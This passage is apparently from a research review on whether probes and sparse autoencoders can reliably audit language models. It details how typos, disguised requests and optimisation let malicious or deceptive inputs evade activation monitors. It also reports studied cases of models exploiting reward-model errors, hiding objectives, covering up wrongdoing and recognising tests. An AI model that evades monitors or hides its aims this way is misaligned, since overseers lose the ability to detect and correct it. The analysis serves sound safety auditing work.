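Averaging may account for most of the gain in consistency. Averaging ten independent directions reduces random error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the standard deviations fell by factors of 2.7 to 3.3. This comparison is rough because recall does not vary in exact proportion to the error in the direction. The results for fur are also identical to those for another network, AlexNet, so one set is probably a copying error.

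Soni and colleagues also claim that the new directions protect against attacks, because pictures altered to fool the classifier stayed closer to those directions. But those attacks targeted the classifier's answer, and an attacker who knew the concept direction could target it instead.

### Truth directions and altered text

Researchers can use language models to test the fourth explanation, that the model's own representation is shallow. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the best case for it in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They fitted more than 2,000 probes to tell true statements from false ones in ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The statements came from four datasets: True-False (simple facts), MMLU (exam questions), OpenBookQA (science questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

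Haller and colleagues altered the statements by adding one to five typos, inserting punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters, or rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also machine-translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated some, which reverses the correct label.

Earlier studies typically trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, so a failure might have come from the probe rather than the activations. Haller and colleagues instead trained and tested a new probe on each altered version of the text. If even this probe does badly, the activations must separate true from false less clearly, at least in a form the probe can learn.

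They used a linear probe and a small neural network, both reading the activation at the last token. A third measure, P(True), uses the model's own answer. The prompt asks whether the statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and the score is

P(True) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters.

To compare alterations, Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

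PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over the N tokens of the text, and P is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

On the original True-False statements, all three measures had an AUC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, whether from typos, punctuation or unusual word order. Haller and colleagues found the same general pattern across models and datasets, and concluded that models learn shallow knowledge tied to the wording of their training text.

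### What the slopes measure

Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a straight line fitted to AUC against perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, the slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two activation probes and −0.64 for P(True). The small neural network's slope was −1.76 on MMLU and reached −5.30 in Llama 3.1 70B.

These slopes are described as standardised, but they cannot be standardised in the usual sense. When a regression has one predictor and both variables are standardised, the slope equals the correlation, which is never below −1. Standardising only perplexity would not explain the slopes either, because each slope would then be the correlation times the standard deviation of the AUCs, and the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be much above 0.5.

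Haller and colleagues do not define the scale of the figures, which may be percentage points of AUC lost per unit of perplexity. This guess fits their remark that a model with a low initial AUC must have a flatter slope, which would not follow if they had standardised the AUC.

If the guess is right, the slopes are a poor way to compare topics. Suppose the same edits triple the perplexity of every text and always cost 20 points of AUC. A topic that starts at a perplexity of 5 rises by 10 units, so its slope is −2. A topic that starts at 20 rises by 40 units, so its slope is only −0.5, although it lost just as much. The topic figures for Llama 3.1 8B look rather like this:

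| MMLU topic | Original perplexity | Original AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 4.99 | 0.77 | −2.25 |
| High school US history | 6.34 | 0.81 | −1.80 |
| Computer security | 20.03 | 0.78 | −0.41 |
| Moral disputes | 21.04 | 0.74 | −0.44 |

Haller and colleagues were surprised that familiar topics were not more robust, and suggested that more training data might do little to improve robustness. The scale of the slopes could explain much of this result. Some mathematics topics combine low perplexity with flat slopes, but their probes started near chance and had little accuracy to lose. Text length may also matter, since the medicine and history questions are several times longer than the others.

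The same problem affects the finding that the 70B model was the least robust. Larger models usually predict text better, so their perplexities tend to be lower and the same drop in AUC produces a steeper slope. Comparing the models' AUCs directly on the same altered statements would avoid this. The problem casts doubt on comparisons of how steep the decline is, but not on the decline itself.

### Shallow knowledge or text that is hard to read

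A falling AUC could mean that the model's knowledge depends on exact wording, or that the model has the knowledge but fails to recognise what the altered statement means. Similarly, a person may know geography well but struggle to read a statement about it that has a comma after every fifth character.

On True-False, Llama's own answers, measured by P(True), also became less accurate as the text became stranger, at least as steeply as the probes did. This matches the case in which both readout and behaviour change while the meaning stays the same, so the probes may be accurately reading a fragile model. The intent probes in the previous section, by contrast, missed messages that the model generally still interpreted correctly. Truth may be the harder test because a typo in the name of a city can hide the one word that determines whether the statement is true, whereas a typo in a request for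 malware leaves the intent obvious.

Some typos may make a true statement false without changing its label, for example when a random edit turns 1945 into 1995. Even a perfect probe would then lose accuracy. Haller and colleagues do not report having people check the altered statements.

Their results are also open to doubt because they read only the last token, the position that made the intent probe vulnerable to typos. They chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. The model may need more layers to process damaged text, so a later layer might separate true from false statements better.

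Translation is also a problem for the shallow-knowledge account. It lowered the AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, cannot fully explain the drop. Other possible explanations are that the model knows fewer facts in French than in English, or that the translations contain errors.

Haller and colleagues also analyzed the MMLU questions that Llama answers correctly. Probes started from a higher AUC on these questions, but the slope was about as steep (−0.67, compared with −0.53 for the full set). This shows that odd wording can degrade the representation of an answer even when the model knows it. But Llama answered the questions in their original form, so the comparison doesn't show whether it could still answer the altered ones.

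One could test this directly by asking the model to rewrite each altered statement in ordinary English before judging it. If the model restored the statements correctly and the AUC recovered, that would suggest the model had the knowledge but had trouble reading the altered text. If the AUC stayed low despite correct rewrites, that would support the shallow-knowledge account. Either problem would have the same effect on a monitor that reads raw messages.

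### One direction or several

A model may separate true from false in every kind of sentence but use a different direction for each kind. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training probes on simple statements and applying them, without retraining, to other forms. Unlike Haller and colleagues, they did not perturb the text.

Bao and colleagues first tested probes on negated statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors. Probes for Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, probes for Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and probes for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on all six. They conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. However, they count any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low standard for a detector.

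In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on trivia questions, and on MMLU, where they did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. When random weights replaced the model's trained ones, the AUC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The direction therefore comes from the model's training, not from the probes.

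Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 55.29% across all answers to 64.06% among the accepted ones. By these figures, it kept about 93% of the correct answers but also accepted about 65% of the wrong ones. The direction carries information about truth in a new setting, but it is a weak filter at this threshold.

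Researchers give three different explanations for why truth probes can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two well-known kinds of truth probe failed on these statements, and attributed the failures to the probing methods. Haller and colleagues found that negation did not lower the AUC when they trained new probes on negated text, and concluded that the representation is sound and the trained probe is at fault. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the model.

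The last two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose true and false affirmative statements differ along (1, 1), and true and false negated statements differ along (−1, 1). A new probe trained on either kind can separate true from false perfectly. But a probe with weights (1, 1) gives true and false negated statements the same average score, because the dot product of the two directions is −1 + 1 = 0. A researcher who trained on both kinds could find a probe with weights (0, 1), which works for both. In this example, the model represents truth in negated statements, but along a different direction than in affirmative ones.

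### How context moves the readout

A truth probe can also score the same statement differently depending on what comes before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how a probe's output changed when related sentences were placed before a statement. In one dataset, the model judged answers to school science questions given supporting facts.

A linear probe on Llama2-7B, trained without supporting facts, assigned correct answers an average probability of 0.50 when no facts were present and 0.78 when they were. It assigned wrong answers an average probability of 0.24 after facts that contradicted them. A good truth readout should respond to relevant evidence in this way.

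The probe's probability should not respond to noise, but when Schouten and colleagues replaced the facts with random characters, it moved about 1.04 times as much as it had with the real facts. Unrelated sentences moved it 0.90 times as much. Training the probe with facts present reduced these figures to 0.52 and 0.58. The measure ignores the direction of each change, so shifts caused by noise may cancel out over many statements, but they would not for an auditor looking at a single reply.

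A truth probe's readout may also reflect what the text asserts rather than what the model would otherwise treat as true. Schouten and colleagues described some of the facts as incorrect and compared two versions of OLMo-7B. In its later layers, the version trained to follow instructions depended more on what the text asserted. If a prompt asserts something false, a probe on that kind of model might therefore give a high score to a conclusion that follows from the falsehood. That score could reasonably represent "true, given this conversation", but a lie detector has to measure whether the claim is true in the world.

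Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction. In Llama2-13B, they pushed the activations for a supporting fact towards "false" and then applied the probe to the statement that followed. The probe's probability that the statement was true fell for statements the fact supported, by about ten percentage points in the largest case, and rose for statements it contradicted. The direction therefore plays some part in how the model draws conclusions. The direction that best detects truth need not be the one that has the most effect on the model, since the direction from a linear classifier had a smaller effect than the one from subtracting average activations, although linear classifiers detected truth more accurately in their tests on Llama2-7B.

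### Directions found without labels

All these probes need someone to label statements as true or false, which may be impossible for questions that people cannot answer. Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a way around this called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes each statement in two versions, one that affirms it (x⁺) and one that denies it (x⁻), and fits a probe p that minimises the average of

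[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term stops the probe from meeting this requirement by assigning 0.5 to every statement.

The weakness is that many properties other than truth meet both requirements. The property could be any yes-or-no property of a statement, such as whether most people believe it or whether it mentions an animal. If p(x⁺) is 1 and p(x⁻) is 0 when the statement has the property, and the reverse when it does not, the two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero. The method also does not determine which end of its direction means "true", because swapping the two ends leaves a zero loss unchanged.

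Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this kind, according to Schouten and colleagues, and found in experiments that such probes miss the model's knowledge when truth is not the most prominent distinction in the data. Levinstein and Herrmann had made the related objection that consistency rules alone cannot single out truth, since commonly held beliefs may satisfy them just as well. A linear probe can express far fewer properties than the proof allows, but which one it finds still depends on how strongly each stands out in the activations.

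Schouten and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used a variant of CCS that looks for a surface in which x⁺ and x⁻ are mirror images, and they say it performs similarly to the original. On the science questions without supporting facts, it reached at most 63% accuracy in Llama2-7B, while a probe trained with labels reached 93%. The information was there, but the search without labels found something else. When the training text included supporting facts, the variant's accuracy rose to 87%, perhaps because agreement with the facts had become the most prominent difference between x⁺ and x⁻.

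Another of their datasets contains descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see, so only the preceding sentence should reveal whether a description is right. A probe trained with the same variant but without those sentences was right 63% of the time, yet it barely responded to them when they were present. The search had probably found a probe that relies on the wording of the descriptions instead, which is known to give away some of the answers in this dataset.

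Labels reduce this problem but don't remove it. If popular belief matches the label on every training statement, a probe for truth and a probe for popular belief will get the same training data. Statements about common misconceptions can distinguish the two, because the popular answer is false.

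## What a safety audit can conclude from these tools

How much a readout's fragility matters depends on how an auditor uses it. Auditors can use a readout to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means, such as reading the training data. They can use it to flag suspicious cases when there are too many cases for people to read. They can also use it to certify that something is absent, for example by concluding that a model was not deceptive because a deception probe never crossed its threshold.

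A readout that suggests hypotheses can be useful even if it is often wrong, since the later check catches its mistakes. When auditors use it to flag cases, errors lead to wasted reviews and missed cases, but auditors can estimate both. Fragility does the most harm to certification, because nobody looks again at a case that raised no alarm. Fragility also tends to cause missed cases. In the typo experiments, David and colleagues found that malicious messages fell below the threshold more readily than harmless ones rose above it.

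### What an alarm tells an auditor, and what no alarm does

As an illustration, suppose a probe reads 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them malicious, with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages. The two columns use the detection rates that David and colleagues measured without typos and with light typos.

| | Detection rate 97.4% | Detection rate 85.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages caught | 974 | 854 |
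| Malicious messages missed | 26 | 146 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Share of flagged messages that are malicious | 49.6% | 46.3% |

More than five times as many malicious messages go undetected, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged messages would hardly notice the difference, because about half of those are malicious in both cases.

The strength of the evidence from any result is its probability for one kind of message divided by its probability for the other. An alarm favours "malicious" by a factor of 0.974/0.01, or about 97, without typos and by about 85 with them. The absence of an alarm favours "harmless" by

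0.99 / 0.026 ≈ 38

without typos, and by

0.99 / 0.146 ≈ 7

with them. Typos therefore weaken the evidence from an alarm by about 12% and the evidence from its absence by about 82%. On datasets that the probe had never seen, it caught only 38.9% of malicious messages. At that rate, the absence of an alarm favours "harmless" by a factor of only 1.6.

An auditor could overlook this because most messages are harmless. If a message raises no alarm, the chance that it is malicious falls from 1% to about 0.03% in the first case and 0.15% in the second. Both figures look reassuringly low, in large part because the auditor had to assume, before using the probe, that only 1% of messages are malicious.

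Certifying a whole collection is harder still. To conclude that none of the 100,000 messages is malicious, an auditor would first have to clear about 1,000 false alarms by some other method. The probe's misses may also have a common cause. If a model gives ten deceptive replies and the probe misses each with an independent probability of 14.6%, the chance that it misses all ten is about 4 in a billion. But if all ten are in a style the probe does not recognise, it could easily miss every one. For example, Fomin's probe on Qwen caught none of the attacks in one unfamiliar dataset.

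It is also unclear which detection rate an auditor should use for deception. Kumar measured the rate on models that had been told to deceive, and leaves open whether the results carry over to models that deceive without being told to. An auditor who used this rate to rule out uninstructed deception would be assuming that they do.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

These calculations assume that nobody is trying to mislead the auditor. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that whether an explanation is useful at all depends on this assumption. The provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing in a cooperative setting, as when developers debug their own model, but have conflicting interests in an adversarial one. The paper's main adversarial example is a bank that must explain why it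 refused a loan to a customer who may want to contest the decision.

Bordt and colleagues found that methods for explaining a single decision after the fact leave the provider a great deal of choice. On one credit dataset, each person had more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if…". On a medical dataset, two classifiers agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their standard explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same. A bank can therefore influence its explanations without lying, because it can choose the classifier, the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, and defend each choice as reasonable.

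Their experiments used tables of personal data rather than language models, but the developer of a probe has similar choices. For example, how well Kumar's probes worked on new writing styles seemed to depend heavily on which layer they read. A developer who wanted a probe to look reliable could report only the best layer, and a regulator who saw only that result could not tell whether the probe did worse on other layers.

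Li and colleagues apply the same two terms to sparse autoencoders, but their main example is a user who writes prompts to manipulate the latents. Unlike the bank, which controls the explanation, this user controls only the input. An auditor checking a developer's claims has to consider both kinds of opponent, since the developer may have chosen a favourable readout and users may later try to evade it.

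Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner in an adversarial setting to ignore the provider's explanations and test the system directly. The examiner must be able to query the system even to check that an explanation is consistent with its decisions, and can use that same access to look for discrimination or other problems without the explanation.

This advice is sound for loan decisions, but it does not fully apply to a model that may behave well for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues compare such a model to a corporate spy who does the job well while secretly pursuing another agenda. Researchers want to read activations because behavioural tests might not expose such a model, but the limits of those tests are not evidence that a particular readout works.

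### The probes behind Gemini's misuse monitoring

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is one of the most detailed published accounts of probes built for real use. It describes how researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that the company has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

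Their robustness tests covered prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and known jailbreaks. For a harder test, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack request to disguise it, and another model checked that the disguised request still drew a harmful response. Gemini rewrote each request only once, without feedback on whether the attack had worked. They had also tried a version with feedback, but it was not significantly better.

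The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the request. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
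| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

A better design almost solved the problem with long prompts, even though the selected probe was trained only on short ones, but it did little to help detect disguised attacks. By the same calculation as before, the selected probe is about 41 times as likely to raise no alarm on an ordinary request as on a known jailbreak, but only about 2.3 times as likely as on a disguised attack. An auditor who tested only known jailbreaks would greatly overestimate how strongly the absence of an alarm indicates an ordinary request.

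The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence. They also set their thresholds to avoid annoying ordinary users, weighting a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable for a service that flags requests, but it would be strange for anyone trying to certify that no attacks had occurred.

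### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a problem deliberately put into a model. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models make. (A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of a person.) According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models.

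Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to the model and its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams found the small set of training documents that described the errors. Some of their evidence came from latents that were highly active on those documents, and some came from prompts that made the model reveal information.

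In this example, a readout suggested a hypothesis. A latent pointed the auditors to certain documents, which they could then read for themselves. If a rewording had switched the latent off, they might have lost some time, but they would not have reached a false conclusion. The latents may not have been necessary. Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search, which compares texts by their overall meaning, could have replicated the fastest team's solution, although other uses of sparse autoencoders did better than that search.

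The model was trained not to reveal its objective under hostile questioning, to make the exercise difficult. As described, this training targeted the model's answers and did not aim to hide the objective from a sparse autoencoder. Success in the exercise is therefore weak evidence that an audit would succeed when someone tries to mislead the readout.

All four teams also examined the same model, which had a hidden objective. We therefore can't infer from the exercise how often auditors would suspect a hidden objective in a model that had none, or how confident they should be after finding nothing. Marks and colleagues call the exercise initial evidence that audits might one day support positive assurances of safety. They warn that their set-up may have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data, because the training documents stated the errors outright.

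### Internal readouts in system cards

Anthropic also uses internal readouts when it assesses its own models, and describes the results in their system cards. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with sparse autoencoder latents and two other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes a long section on the model's internals, which covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, destructive actions, cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing, and signs that it recognised a test without saying so. According to *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the card, an automated system searched for latents related to concepts such as deception and distress and used them to flag material in samples of training transcripts.

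The card also describes a causal check in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being in a test. It had done the same with an earlier model in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test should behave worse when those representations are suppressed. Unchanged behaviour is some reassurance, but only if the intervention removed the recognition. An auditor relying on a fragile readout could wrongly conclude that it had, when the model still recognised the test in some other way.

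The Mythos card's section on robustness against adaptive attackers covers attempts to hijack the model while it writes code, uses a computer or browses the web. The card has no comparable section on attacks against the internal readouts. But the assessment does not rely on the readouts alone, since Anthropic presents reports from trial use, automated audits and other tests as its main evidence of how the model behaves. It concludes that the risk from misaligned models is "very low, but higher than for previous models", which is more cautious than certifying that deception is absent.

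### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

There are reasons to doubt sparse autoencoders besides their fragility to adversarial inputs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Four of its members later worked on the Gemini probes.

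In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested the weaker claim that an autoencoder could do worse than other methods on its own and still detect cases they miss. They combined autoencoder-based probes with ordinary classifiers, but found no combination that consistently did better than ordinary classifiers combined with each other. In a later post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative for comparison.

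More recent work questions whether the latents correspond to a model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, so the figure should not be applied directly to real models. But the result raises a problem for certification even when there is no attack. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, an auditor can't use the dictionary to find that concept and may not know that anything is missing.

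Autoencoders can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses. Smith and colleagues tested detection, where a labelled dataset already defines what to look for. The auditors in Anthropic's exercise did not know what they were looking for, and a method that finds concepts without labels is more useful in that situation.

### Whether a fragile signal still adds evidence

A fragile readout can be useful if it makes different errors from other checks. Suppose a second monitor reads only the text and misses 15% of malicious messages, also with 1% false alarms. If the two monitors' misses are independent, both miss only 0.146 × 0.15, or about 2.2%, of the malicious messages with typos. No alarm from either monitor would then be about 45 times as likely for a harmless message as for a malicious one with typos, rather than 7 times, but there would be nearly twice as many false alarms. If every malicious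 message that gets past the probe also gets past the second monitor, the ratio stays at about 7.

The results for Gemini suggest that probes and language models make different errors in practice. The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Flash missed fewer disguised attacks and attacks spread over several turns. Google DeepMind's researchers also built a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

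A cascade saves money by not sending the language model requests that the probe scores as clearly harmless. An attacker can therefore evade both classifiers with an edit that moves a malicious request from the uncertain range to the clearly harmless range, even if the language model would have caught it. An operator could at least estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of the apparently harmless requests to the language model.

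Critics think such a readout can do harm even if some of its information is correct. Bordt and colleagues warn that explanations may persuade people that a decision was objective when it was not. A clean result from a deception probe could do similar harm if it led a developer to cut back on other tests. Kumar notes in a review of earlier research that researchers have defeated some activation monitors by optimising against them.

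The two positions are closer than they appear, because calculating the value of a second signal requires knowing its miss rate and how much its errors overlap with the other monitor's. Both are unknown for a readout that nobody has tested under realistic conditions. The cases that such a readout flags may still be worth reading, since a reviewer can judge each one, but nobody can say how much evidence the absence of an alarm provides.

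### What an auditor should report

An audit report should first show how the readout responds to changes that preserve meaning, such as typos, paraphrases and different formatting. Such changes are common. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. People should check a sample of the altered texts, because otherwise the auditor could mistake a change in meaning for a failure of the readout. The report should give the detection rate at the threshold the auditor will use, not only an AUC.

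An audit report should also say how many positive cases the auditor tested. If a detector catches all n cases in a random sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the miss rate p. An auditor therefore needs about 300 positive cases with no misses to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. Zhang and colleagues' deception probe caught all 37 deceptive records at a 5% false-alarm rate, but its true miss rate could still be nearly 8%.

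Random samples don't measure worst-case performance, so the report also needs results from people who tried to make the readout fail. These testers should know about any filtering or second classifier the monitor uses, because a real attacker may learn about it too. The auditor should state how much access, time and computing power the testers had, and whether the success rate is per attempt or per attacker. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If every attempt fails, the auditor can conclude only that these testers did not find a weakness with the resources they had.

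For every altered input, the auditor should record both the readout and how the model's behaviour changed. Google DeepMind, for example, checked that disguised requests still drew harmful responses. This check matters because a disguise that makes the request harmless should not count as a successful attack. Both measurements need to come from the same inputs, unlike in the typo experiments.

The report should also state the readout's layer, token position and training examples, and the alternatives the developer tried. Google DeepMind's researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on a separate set of data. This is good practice if the final test uses other data, as theirs did, but a developer who used the final test to choose the probe would overstate its accuracy. In an adversarial setting, the examiner should choose the test examples.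 The report should also compare the readout with a simple classifier that uses only the text, to show whether the activations add anything.

How much causal evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. A probe can reliably flag malicious messages even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads, as long as that direction stays correlated with them. To claim that the model represents deception and acts on it, an auditor has to change the activation along the supposed deception direction and check whether behaviour changes as expected. The auditor also has to compare the result with changes of the same size along random directions, because any large enough disturbance can alter what a model does.

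A negative result from such a test is harder to interpret. Boxo and colleagues found that a model can have many directions from which a probe can detect deception. If an auditor removes one of them and the model behaves as before, the model may never have used that direction, or it may be using another.
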